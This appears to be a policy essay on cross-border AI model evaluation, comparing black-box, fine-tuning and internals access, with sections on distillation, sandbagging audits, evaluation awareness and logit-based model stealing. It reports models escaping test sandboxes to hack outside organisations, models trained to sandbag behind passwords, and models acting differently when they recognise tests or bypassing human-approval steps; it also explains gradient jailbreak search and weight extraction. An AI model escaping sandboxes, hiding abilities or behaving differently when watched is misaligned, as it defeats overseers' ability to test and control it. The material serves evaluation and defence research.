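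Deeper access gives an evaluator gradients, which allow a systematic search for harmful prompts. Casper and colleagues point out that many black-box attacks are roundabout versions of that search. Researchers produced some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients on an open-weight model, then trying the resulting prompts on the closed one. These attacks show how useful gradients are, but also that a black-box evaluator can sometimes use gradients from another model. An American institute testing a closed Chinese model could prepare its attacks on the same company's open models, which are probably similar to the closed one.

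In 2021, while lobbying on a draft of the EU's AI Act, Google claimed there would "always be better methods" of verifying an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google had a point about source code, which reveals little about how a trained model behaves, but the claim doesn't apply to weights and activations.

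The argument is convincing as a warning against treating a clean black-box test as proof of safety. It is weaker as a reason to refuse black-box access when no deeper access is available, because any dangerous ability evaluators found would still be real.

### Distillation

Every answer an evaluator receives is also a possible training example. To distil a model, a developer collects prompts and the stronger model's answers to them, then trains its own model to reproduce those answers. For a prompt x with answer tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the weaker model's weights to reduce

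−Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where q is the probability the weaker model gives to the next token of the recorded answer. Over many examples it comes to answer similar prompts as the stronger model would. The developer needs no access to the stronger model's weights. Log-probabilities would make the copying more efficient, because they show how the stronger model rated the alternatives at each step as well as which token it chose. That is a reason for a host to leave them out of a black-box agreement.

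The stronger model can also help train a weaker one through reinforcement learning, in which the weaker model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. The stronger model can write the tasks or grade the attempts.

American companies have accused Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. The suspicion intensified after DeepSeek's breakthrough release in early 2025, when many American observers wondered how the company had achieved so much so cheaply. In February 2026, three leading US developers disclosed what they described as extraction campaigns, according to Just Security. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions to harvest outputs systematically. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the most detailed figures:

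| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against a rubric, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic alleged that the three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and reached Claude through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms. It described this evidence but did not publish it.

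Anthropic's post contains no reply from the three companies. When US agencies made a similar accusation in September, Beijing called it groundless. A more substantial defence is that distillation is normal. Anthropic itself calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method" and says that leading companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones. It objects to a competitor distilling its models in breach of its terms and regional restrictions. Fortune (2026) presented the affair as partly a dispute about where standard industry practice begins. A breach of contract is easier to establish than the effect on the Chinese models, since nobody outside the companies can say how much of those models' ability came from Claude.

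An evaluator's queries would add little to the volume of this traffic. Ten thousand test prompts are about one-fifteenth of the traffic that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, and less than a thousandth of what it attributed to MiniMax. A state that wanted Claude's outputs for training would do better to buy them from a reseller than to collect them under its own name, through an account that the host caps and logs.

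But a query cap that protects the host also weakens the test. With 10,000 queries, the 3/n bound allows up to 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. With 150,000 queries it would allow only 2,000, but the evaluator would then have as many exchanges as DeepSeek allegedly collected. A sensible agreement would limit the amount of text returned as well as the number of queries, because a few hundred long records of an agent at work could be quite useful as training data, while ten thousand multiple-choice answers are almost useless.

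The stronger variants also make each query more useful for distillation. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. An evaluator with access to raw reasoning would get directly what those companies tried to extract through the public product. New models are attractive targets too. When Anthropic released one during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Distilling a helpful-only model could pass on dangerous abilities without the refusals.

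Musk has suggested that companies could audit their logs to deter distillation by a rival that tests their models. I expect auditors could easily measure how much the rival queried a model but would struggle to tell whether it was testing the model or distilling it. Anthropic lists heavy volume in a few areas and many variations on the same prompt as signs of distillation, and a thorough capability test looks much the same.

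### What the host learns from the questions

The evaluator also reveals information to the host, whose logs record every prompt, including attempts the evaluator later abandons. A series of questions about one step in growing a pathogen would show the host which step the visiting government thinks is hardest and how much its experts know about it.

Black-box access lets the evaluator keep the answer key to itself. The host sees the question and the model's reply but not the score, the passing mark or the comparison with other models. This protects little for a multiple-choice question, since a competent host can work out the right answer. It protects more when the evaluator has to judge whether a long plan would work.

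The host can train its next model on the questions, so the visiting institute would have to write new ones for every round. Few experts can write good questions about weapons, and it takes them a long time. The institute could mix in decoys, but these would count toward the query cap. Or it could ask about harmless tasks that require similar skills, but the results might not carry over to the dangerous ones.

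Casper and colleagues discuss an arrangement that would reduce the exposure somewhat, in which the host gives evaluators a mock version of the model for developing their tests and runs only the finished tests on the real one. If the evaluators could keep the mock version on their own machines, the host would never see their drafts and failed attempts. It would still see the final questions, which matter most, so the evaluators still couldn't use classified ones.

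### OpenAI and Anthropic as rival testers

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API, and both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside their models so that the tests could run. OpenAI looked for worrying tendencies but did not try to estimate how likely they were to cause real-world harm.

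The results were useful but easy to misread. Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, but in one scenario they did about as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. Two companies on reasonable terms can correct such an error in a footnote. If a grader's mistakes led a Chinese institute to report that an American model was unsafe, Washington might well suspect malice. An agreement between governments would need to give the host time to check findings before publication.

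The company whose models were tested also learned from the tests. Anthropic examined OpenAI's models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), whistleblowing, self-preservation and support for human misuse, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. OpenAI wrote that some of the tests were valuable because they explored areas outside its usual research. Companies that want to improve their models benefit from seeing each other's test questions, but an intelligence agency would see revealing its questions as a loss.

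Early in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and their lawyers discussed testing each other's models again under a binding contract. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the talks in September, and *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, summarised the terms. Each company would get API access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and each promised not to retain the other's data.

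*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the talks reached the contract stage before the companies dropped the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan suggests distillation, trade secrets and liability as obstacles. Musk said liability "would be enormous" if a company released a model after a rival had raised the alarm. These explanations are plausible, but there is no evidence that any of them ended the talks. The Reuters report covered in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) at least shows that both companies worry about trade secrets when outsiders test their models.

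Musk's own proposal, made on 15 September, went further than the draft contract. He wanted companies to open their APIs to competitors before each release, so that each company would run its safety tests on all the others' models. *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that he also called for American and Chinese companies to cooperate, though experts doubted that the coming Trump–Xi meeting would produce a sweeping AI deal. The same day, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that OpenAI was working on safety measures with its two main competitors.

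The abandoned deal is a discouraging precedent. The two companies did not sign it, even though it covered only models already on sale and they had tested each other before and could sue each other in the same courts. The comparison is not exact, because governments have a stronger interest in cross-border dangers than companies do and can compel or reward participation. But a US–China agreement would lack one of the draft's main protections, an enforceable promise to delete the other side's data.

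### When a test reaches real systems

In 2026, several models being tested for hacking skills broke into real organisations. In the best-known case, OpenAI models were supposed to solve a cyber test in a sandbox, a closed environment for running programs safely. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that they instead looked for existing solutions, broke out onto the internet and, without being told to, hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers. They also hacked other companies, and OpenAI took several days to notice. Musk said it took a week and that the agents had gained administrator rights on OpenAI's own servers.

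Anthropic then checked its own records and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations from supposedly sealed environments, beginning as early as April. The Center for AI Safety reports that one of the models uploaded malicious code to a software repository and tried to access money it had no permission to use. By September the company had disclosed four incidents. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

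These were accidents in companies' tests of their own models. If a Chinese state institute tested an American model through an API, the model would stay on American servers, but the institute's machines would normally carry out the model's commands. If a flaw in the sandbox let the model attack an American hospital or bank, the attack would come from a Chinese government body's address. The victim would have good reason to call it a Chinese cyberattack. The institute would say it was an accident, but a state that had used the test as cover for a real attack would say the same.

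The American company's logs would help by showing what the institute had asked the model to do, but they might not settle the matter. A hacking test necessarily contains instructions to break into something, and testers often tell the model that the target is fictional. The Chinese institute might also reject the logs as evidence, since the American company could have edited them. If several days passed before anyone noticed, as with OpenAI, the two governments would be arguing about intent while the damage spread.

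With black-box access, the host can stop the model by closing the API, which it could not do if the evaluator had a copy of the weights. This helps only if someone is watching, so an agreement could require the host to monitor cyber tests live and the evaluator to announce each test and the addresses it will use. The obvious place to report a breakout would be the incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September.

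The host could also run the sandbox as well as the model. An escape would then start from the host's own network, so it would be hard to mistake for a foreign attack. But the visitor would have to hand over the whole practice network, including the vulnerabilities it had planted there, which would reveal much more than a list of prompts. The risk of an escape is one more reason to leave hacking tests out of a first exchange and begin with questions that need no tools, such as those on biology.

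## Fine-tuning access

A model that shows no dangerous ability in a black-box test may still have one. Fine-tuning helps an evaluator check for this, because a model that already has an ability will often show it after a little training on the task. But the evaluator has to supply the training material, and the host can read it.

### Training a model through an interface

The evaluator writes examples, each consisting of a prompt and the answer it wants, and uploads them to the owner's servers. The servers run each example through a copy of the model and compute the loss, which is higher the less probable the model finds the wanted answer. They then adjust the weights slightly to reduce it:

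new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. After many steps, the owner gives the evaluator a name for the tuned copy. The evaluator uses that name to query the copy as it would any other model, but never receives the weights.

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* says the company's commercial fine-tuning service accepts as few as 10 examples, and that a job may take minutes or hours. But OpenAI is closing the service. *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on the company's user forum, quotes a notice that existing customers can start new jobs only until 6 January 2027. A government that promised fine-tuning access to an OpenAI model might therefore have to ask the company to keep a service running for evaluators.

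Supervised fine-tuning always uses the same loss, and the evaluator chooses only the examples. With a custom loss function, the evaluator also decides what the training rewards. For example, the evaluator might have the model attempt a task and reward successful attempts, without showing it a correct answer.

The evaluator doesn't have to reveal its formula to do this. Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* explains how the company's training service, Tinker, divides the work. The server calculates the log-probabilities ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on of the tokens in the training text and returns them. The evaluator's computer works out the loss L and how much L would change with each log-probability, gᵢ = ∂L/∂ℓᵢ. It sends those numbers back, and the server uses them to find the gradient for the weights θ:

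∂L/∂θ = Σ gᵢ × ∂ℓᵢ/∂θ

Running a custom loss function on the customer's machine takes one and a half times the computation of ordinary training and up to three times as long. Fireworks AI, a cloud company, also describes this arrangement. The host still sees the training text. The evaluator receives log-probabilities, so a host that allowed this would be granting access to log-probabilities as well as fine-tuning.

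Commercial fine-tuning services filter customers' training data. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* states that training sets must pass an automated screening. According to Microsoft's documentation, its Azure service fails jobs that contain harmful training data and tests the tuned model for harmful responses before the customer can use it. Examples about pathogens or break-ins could easily fail such checks. Charnock and colleagues therefore list "unfiltered" fine-tuning as the form of access an evaluator needs, which a host would have to arrange as an exception.

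### Why training gives a better upper bound

The worst behaviour an evaluator finds by prompting is a lower bound on what the model can do. A tuned model's score is also a lower bound, because a team with more money or better data might train it further. But if tuning reliably brings out more than prompting does, the tuned score is a cautious estimate of what someone limited to prompts could achieve, because it errs on the high side.

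In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. They used eight methods of "unlearning" (training meant to remove knowledge) and ended up with 65 models, including one that other researchers had published. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with 11 attacks, five that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model's activations or weights.

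The original model answered 70 per cent of the questions in a multiple-choice biology test correctly. The best model from each of eight unlearning methods scored between 24 and 32 per cent, about what guessing would give. The strongest prompt attacks raised these scores to 39 per cent at most. The strongest attacks on activations or weights raised seven of the eight to between 57 and 71 per cent. The eighth resisted, but unlearning had badly damaged its general abilities.

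Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute also contributed a prompt attack that most of the team knew nothing about, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. No tuning run took more than 16 steps. If these results carry over from one small model to much larger ones, a host that suppressed a model's dangerous knowledge before showing the model to visitors would run a real risk of discovery.

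OpenAI used fine-tuning in 2025 to help decide whether to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They trained one version for biology, giving it a web browser, and another for hacking, using 264 practice challenges. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

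The biology version improved much on many tests, partly because it had stopped refusing. It still did worse than OpenAI's o3 model on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and led by a point on that one. The hacking version's gain on professional challenges was within the margin of error, and no model that OpenAI tested could break into any of five simulated networks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the tuned versions had not reached "High" capability, the level at which a model would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the models' maximum capability, because their training data were limited and their tools simple. Even so, failing to find danger after this much training is much stronger evidence of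 safety than failing to find it after prompting.

### The auditing game on sandbagging

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI compared output-only, internals-based and training-based methods on models designed to underperform (Taylor, Black et al., 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to identify which were sandbagging.

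The red team had trained two of the five models to underperform unless the input contained a hidden "password", which let the team prove that the ability was still there. Of these two, Cedar imitated a much smaller model across many kinds of task, while Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. The other three models were honest, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as piling up double negatives, to attract suspicion.

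The blue team had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, and classified one of the five correctly. It suspected all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". With another 80 person-hours and permission to train them, it classified two correctly.

| Method | What the blue team did | How it performed |
|---|---|---|
| Output-only | Read transcripts and varied the prompts | Missed Cedar, raised suspicion of Oak, and wrongly implicated the honest models |
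| Internals-based | Used probes, simple detectors that look for signs of deception in the activations | Pointed to Cedar but not Oak, and reacted to harmless double negatives |
| Training-based | Trained four of the five models, each time on a single correct answer to a test task | Exposed Cedar, but also raised some honest models' scores |

The final score of two out of five understates how effective training can be. The blue team ran out of time before it could train any model on the hacking challenges, the only tasks that would have exposed Oak. When the researchers tried this after the game, training on one demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. By then they knew which model they were looking for, so this is weaker evidence than a success during the game.

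The training task also had to match the hidden ability. Training Oak on tasks other than hacking barely improved its hacking. A demonstration from a science test did raise Cedar's hacking score by 17 points, but this was because Cedar was holding back on both science and hacking.

Only one team played the game. Taylor and colleagues warn that their password-trained models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags without having been trained to. Such a model might perform well whenever it detected that it was in training, and continue to underperform elsewhere.

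### Does training reveal an ability or add one?

Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, while the demonstration raised it by 35. Some of the gain from the demonstration may therefore have been new skill, or skill that better instruction would also have brought out of an honest model. Teaching was more clearly involved in noughts and crosses. After a single demonstration, most of the models scored close to 100 per cent, but the opponent always played the same way, so they only had to repeat the moves they had seen.

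An evaluator can catch this kind of memorising by testing the tuned model on problems that were not in its training data. It can also give the same training to a reference model that has nothing to hide, and subtract that model's gain:

revealed ability ≈ (target after − target before) − (reference after − reference before)

In the experiment by Che and colleagues, the original Llama model can serve as the reference. The strongest attack on its activations or weights raised its score from 70 to 71 per cent, while the same kind of attack raised one of the unlearned models from 24 to 71 per cent. Subtracting the original model's 1-point gain from the unlearned model's 47-point gain gives an estimate of 46 points of revealed ability. The comparison slightly inflates the estimate, because a model that starts at 70 per cent has less room to improve, but 16 steps of training are unlikely to have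 taught a model 46 points' worth of biology.

A visiting evaluator would rarely have such a good reference model unless the host supplied a checkpoint from before the safety training. With an unrelated reference model, the evaluator would have to ignore small gains, because honest models can improve too. In the auditing game, the honest reference model gained 10 points on one set of reasoning tasks, and an honest test model gained 10 points on science questions.

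Reinforcement fine-tuning provides another check. It strengthens the attempts that score well, so OpenAI warns customers that it cannot help a model that never succeeds. If the training works, the model must sometimes have succeeded beforehand. Failed training doesn't show that the model lacks the ability, because a model that deliberately failed every time would leave the training nothing to strengthen.

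Evaluators should also separate a model's skill from its willingness to comply. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) concluded from an early experiment that fine-tuning had removed a model's guardrails and revealed behaviour that was already there, because the model then complied with kinds of request absent from the training data. Wallace and colleagues reported results for a version of gpt-oss trained only to stop refusing, so any further gain in the biology version must have come from its biology training or its practice with the browser.

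How much it matters whether fine-tuning added an ability or revealed a hidden one depends on what the governments want to know. If thieves could steal the model and afford the same training, an added ability is nearly as worrying as a hidden one. But only a hidden ability supports an accusation that the host or the model concealed something. The governments should specify in their agreement which kind of ability the visiting evaluators are testing for, because a host might accept a finding that its model could become dangerous but reject an accusation of cheating.

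### What the visitor takes away

Fine-tuning access would let a visiting institute adapt a model to its own purposes and use it. If a Chinese team tuned an American model to find flaws in a certain type of router, it could use that model on real routers for as long as the access lasted. The host keeps the weights, so it can cap queries and end the session, but the test would hardly work with the usual filters in place. The visitors would also learn which training data undo the company's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues warn that such datasets could aid misuse if they leaked. The visitors could also try them on any open-weight model from the same company.

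Fine-tuning access would only partly help the visitors establish whether the model is the real one. Tuning may reveal abilities that the host has suppressed in a strong model, but it cannot reveal that the host is presenting a weak model as its best. The third honest model in the auditing game, Yew, was a small model that the red team had padded to look larger. The blue team was 95 per cent confident that it was sandbagging. Analysis after the game suggested that training would have correctly lowered that suspicion, because Yew had no hidden abilities. A host that substituted a weak model could pass for the same reason.

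To check that the host had carried out the training, visiting evaluators could include an invented fact among the examples and ask the tuned model about it. A correct answer would show that the host had trained some model on their data, but not which one.

### A visiting team with secret data

In a black-box test the evaluator can keep its answers to itself. Supervised fine-tuning requires it to hand over questions and answers together.

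An American team might want to know whether a closed Chinese model could help someone grow a dangerous virus. Government virologists could write 200 problems for the team, drawing partly on classified work. Each problem would describe a procedure that went wrong, and its answer would explain how to fix it. The team would train the model on 100 of the problems and their answers, then test it on the other 100 without showing it the answers.

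The host would end up with 100 solved problems and 100 unsolved ones. The solved ones would come close to a manual for the steps where an inexperienced weapon-maker is most likely to fail. The Chinese government could read them, and so could anyone who broke into the company's servers, so the test might spread knowledge that both governments want to contain.

The simplest remedy is to upload less. In the auditing game, one demonstration was enough to bring out the hidden abilities of both sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, so the team might use a single solved problem whose solution is already public. The host would still see the test questions, and one example might not be enough for a model that hides its ability better than these two did.

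The team could also train and test the model on harmless stand-ins, such as problems with growing a virus that infects only plants. Similarly, most of OpenAI's biology tests for gpt-oss were benign tasks that measured skills an attacker would need. Stand-ins expose almost no secrets, and they should work on a model that holds back across all of biology. They could fail on a model that holds back only on dangerous pathogens, as training on other tasks failed on Oak. A host with something to hide would want to present that sort of model.

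With a custom loss function, the team could hide its virologists' answers from the host. The model would write its own answers, and the team would score them on its own computer and send back only numbers. The host would still see the questions and could work out which of the model's answers had scored well. This works only if the model succeeds at least occasionally, because otherwise there are no good answers to reward.

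Encrypted processing, on chips that hide data even from the machine's owner, would protect the full set of examples if the hardware could be trusted. But the host would have to let a rival train the host's model on material the host could not inspect. Charnock and colleagues say such privacy tools must probably become more efficient and easier to use before companies can rely on them at scale. The tuned model would also have absorbed some of the secret knowledge, so a host that kept the model could get at that knowledge by asking it questions.

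The host should delete the tuned model after the test, which stops the visitors from using it later. Ordinary commercial terms would not be enough, since OpenAI keeps customers' tuned models available until it retires the model they came from, and stores copies from the last three passes through the training data. An agreement would have to cover those copies as well as the uploaded files. Even then, the visitors could not confirm that the host had kept nothing, and deletion cannot make the host's staff forget what they have already read.

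For the most sensitive problems, the team would do better to use the same company's open-weight models, if the company has released any, as it could when preparing prompt attacks. The Americans can train one on all 100 problems in their own laboratory, then train the closed model only on public examples and stand-ins. They would still have to guess how much more the closed model could do. A Chinese team would find this harder, because the leading American companies keep the weights of their strongest models private and release few others.

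## Access to a model's internals

Access to a model's internals lets evaluators study how it works, which fine-tuning alone does not. It can make test scores more precise, and it may show that a model has recognised a test even if the model never says so. The main published results on closed models come from developers who examined their own models, so it is hard to say how much a visiting team would achieve in a few weeks.

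### Probabilities, probes, steering and gradients

Token probabilities make a capability score less noisy. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly with probability p. An evaluator who samples one answer records a 1 or a 0, while an evaluator who can read the probabilities records p itself. With one sampled answer per question, the variance of the recorded scores has two parts:

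variance = Var(p) + average of p(1 − p)

Var(p) comes from differences in difficulty between questions. The other term comes from chance in sampling the answers, and it disappears when the evaluator reads the probabilities instead. If p is 0.3 for half the questions and 0.7 for the rest, the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.04. On a test of 100 questions, that cuts the standard error from 5 percentage points to 2. An evaluator who sampled one answer per question would need 625 questions to get the same standard error. Charnock and colleagues list such direct estimates as a benefit of log-probabilities. The benefit shrinks when a model reasons at length before answering, because p then depends on the reasoning, which the evaluator still has to sample.

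Activations let an evaluator look for a concept inside the model with a probe. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for test recognition from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to an AI evaluator, the other that it was talking to a real user. The difference between the average activations a on the two sets gives a direction v, and the probe scores a new prompt by how far its activation points that way:

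v = average a (evaluator prompts) − average a (real-user prompts)

score = a · v / |v|

Heidari and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which only flips the sign. The evaluator must also choose a layer and a token to read. Heidari and colleagues read the last token of the prompt, whereas *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) describes averaging the score over all tokens. This choice can determine the result, as it did in the middle layers of the model Nemotron3-49B, where the last-token score was close to chance but the average separated tests from real conversations.

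A probe only reads activations. Steering alters them, by adding a multiple of v while the model runs:

new a = a + αv

With a negative α, the model should behave less like it does in tests. A probe can show that a concept is present when a model misbehaves, but the evaluator needs steering, or a similar method, to show that the concept affects the behaviour.

An evaluator can use gradients to search for failures. The evaluator picks a harmful reply and calculates how a small change at each position in the prompt would affect the reply's probability. One backward pass through the network gives all these sensitivities. The evaluator uses them to rank possible word substitutions, tries the most promising, keeps the best and repeats. The evaluator can also search over activations instead of words. This allows a wider range of changes, but it may find an internal state that no real prompt would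 produce. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, add that odd patterns in the gradients can be a sign of a backdoor.

An agreement should list permission to read a model's internals separately from permission to alter them, because the risks to the host differ. Reading the internals exposes the host's design. Altering them gives the visitor some control over the model's behaviour, including its refusals, and the visitor doesn't have to submit training data that the host could screen.

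### Analysis without a copy of the weights

Under de facto white-box access, the evaluator does all this through an interface. For example, the evaluator might send the host a program that records one layer's activations on 10,000 prompts. The host's servers run the program and return the results.

This arrangement protects the weights only if the host limits the data it returns to the evaluator. Most of a model's weights are in matrices that turn one vector into another, y = Mx. An evaluator who records x and y for enough linearly independent inputs can solve for M. A matrix with 8,192 rows and columns takes 8,192 pairs of vectors. Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients make it easier to reconstruct parts of a model, possibly even its weights.

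Copying a model this way requires exporting at least roughly as many numbers as the model has weights. At two bytes per number, a model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes, while the activations of one layer with a width of 8,192, on 10,000 prompts, take up about 160 megabytes. A host could therefore cap exports far below the size of the model and still allow a good deal of probing. The host would also have to check the visitor's programs, which could hide a few valuable weights in a result that looks harmless. Tlaie and Farrell list several techniques that need only one layer at a time, so the host need not give access to the whole model at once.

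### Detecting and suppressing evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is the main reason to want access to a model's internals, because what a model writes is not a reliable sign of whether it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent of tests, against 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. Yet the rate of unprompted mentions of a test was lower for Opus 4.6, at 2.3 per cent against 11.0 per cent. An evaluator who counted only the unprompted mentions would have concluded that the newer model recognised fewer tests. Heidari and colleagues cite another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being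 tested so often.

In April 2026 Anthropic published unusually detailed figures on unspoken test recognition in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos Preview. The company used a tool that turns activations into short English descriptions, and applied it to simulated conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour. Of the model's turns, 83.0 per cent showed no sign of test recognition, 9.4 per cent were ambiguous, and 7.6 per cent showed recognition, mostly unspoken. The tool detected recognition in only seven of about 2,700 turns of real coding work at the company. However, coding is less dramatic than the simulated scenarios, and Anthropic notes that real high-stakes situations might also look like tests to the model.

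In one scenario, the model played a shopping assistant on a darknet market, and a simulated user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. It refused. Its written reasoning was about nuclear proliferation, but the tool described the model's activations as "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". The model might well have refused a real buyer too, but evaluators could not tell that from the refusal alone.

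Anthropic then steered an early version of the model away from the concepts of being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when watched. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with people trying to misuse it. The steered model still misbehaved less than the unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.

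In June Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Mythos 5, at a tenth of the steering strength. Suppressing the concept of behaving differently when watched clearly reduced the model's talk of tests and increased its misbehaviour. The largest increases were in accepting claims of authority it could not verify and in bypassing steps that required human approval. The other two concepts had weaker effects. As a control, Anthropic also steered with irrelevant contrasts, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. These had comparable or smaller effects on misbehaviour, so part of the increase may come simply from disturbing the model. Help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons stayed close to zero throughout.

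The same month, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, though the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. Recognising a test can make a model look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes cases in which the model's activations suggested that it took the setting for a fake test of whether it would refuse, yet it complied with the harmful request.

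These experiments measured willingness to misbehave. To look for hidden skill, Anthropic relied on text, checking 800 transcripts of the 5.1 model's dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging. It generally found no signs that would have affected the results. These system cards don't show whether suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested raises its score on such tests.

### How far to trust the detectors

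To check a detector of unspoken test recognition, researchers need to know when the model has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. The scores in the table give the chance that their method ranks a randomly chosen response with the sign above one without it, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

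| Detector | How it works | Best version's median score on four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Measures how far an activation points in a chosen direction | 66% |
| Jacobian Lens | Translates an activation into the words it makes more likely | 72% |
| Activation Oracle | Uses a tuned copy of the model to answer questions about an activation | 63% |

Even these scores overstate how well the detectors work, because each is the best score from at least ten versions. On one of the four datasets, all three detectors did no better than chance. However, the researchers built the detectors on the original model, before they trained it to use the sign. A detector built on the model under test might do better.

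Steering also did worse than simply telling the model in the prompt that it was not being evaluated. On a standard multiple-choice exam, the trained model used the sign in 99.7 per cent of its answers. Steering it towards real use lowered that to 90.6 per cent, while the prompt lowered it to 0.1 per cent. A cleverer model might not believe the prompt, but any evaluator with black-box access can try it.

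Heidari and colleagues found a layer in each of their six open-weight models where a probe separated test prompts from real ones with a score above 70 per cent. But the probe's score on a given prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four models it was no stronger than for a random direction. The probes may still be right, because the models hardly ever mentioned tests. However, Anthropic's three ways of measuring awareness in Mythos 5 also agreed only weakly. Strong steering can cause problems too, and at some settings it made Qwen3-32B return empty answers.

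Such weak tools would lead to disputes between rivals. If an American team accused a Chinese model of recognising its tests based on a probe, the Chinese company could get a different result by choosing another layer or probe. In the auditing game on sandbagging, probes identified only one of the two models that were deliberately underperforming.

### How logits reveal a model's width

A model computes its logits by multiplying a hidden vector h by an output matrix W. The hidden vector has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens, often several thousand compared with tens of thousands. In a tiny model with a hidden vector of 2 numbers and a vocabulary of 4 tokens, the rows of W might be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1).

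| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Logits (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| B | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| C | (5, 0) | (5, 0, 5, 10) |

The logits for C equal twice the logits for A minus the logits for B. The logits for any further prompt would also be a combination of those for A and B, because every hidden vector is a combination of (3, 1) and (1, 2). The evaluator concludes that the logit vectors have rank 2, meaning that only two of them are independent, and that the hidden width is 2. For a real model, the evaluator collects more logit vectors than the width could plausibly be and counts how many are independent. Rounding errors make this count unreliable, so the evaluator looks for a sharp drop in the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the data vary in each independent direction.

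Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did this to commercial models. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five likeliest tokens, but it let customers add a bias B to the logit of a chosen token. The team used a large bias to push token i into the top five beside a reference token R. The two log-probabilities y then gave the difference between the original logits z:

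zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

By repeating this across the vocabulary, they recovered whole logit vectors. OpenAI had given permission in advance and confirmed the widths.

| OpenAI model | Width recovered | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
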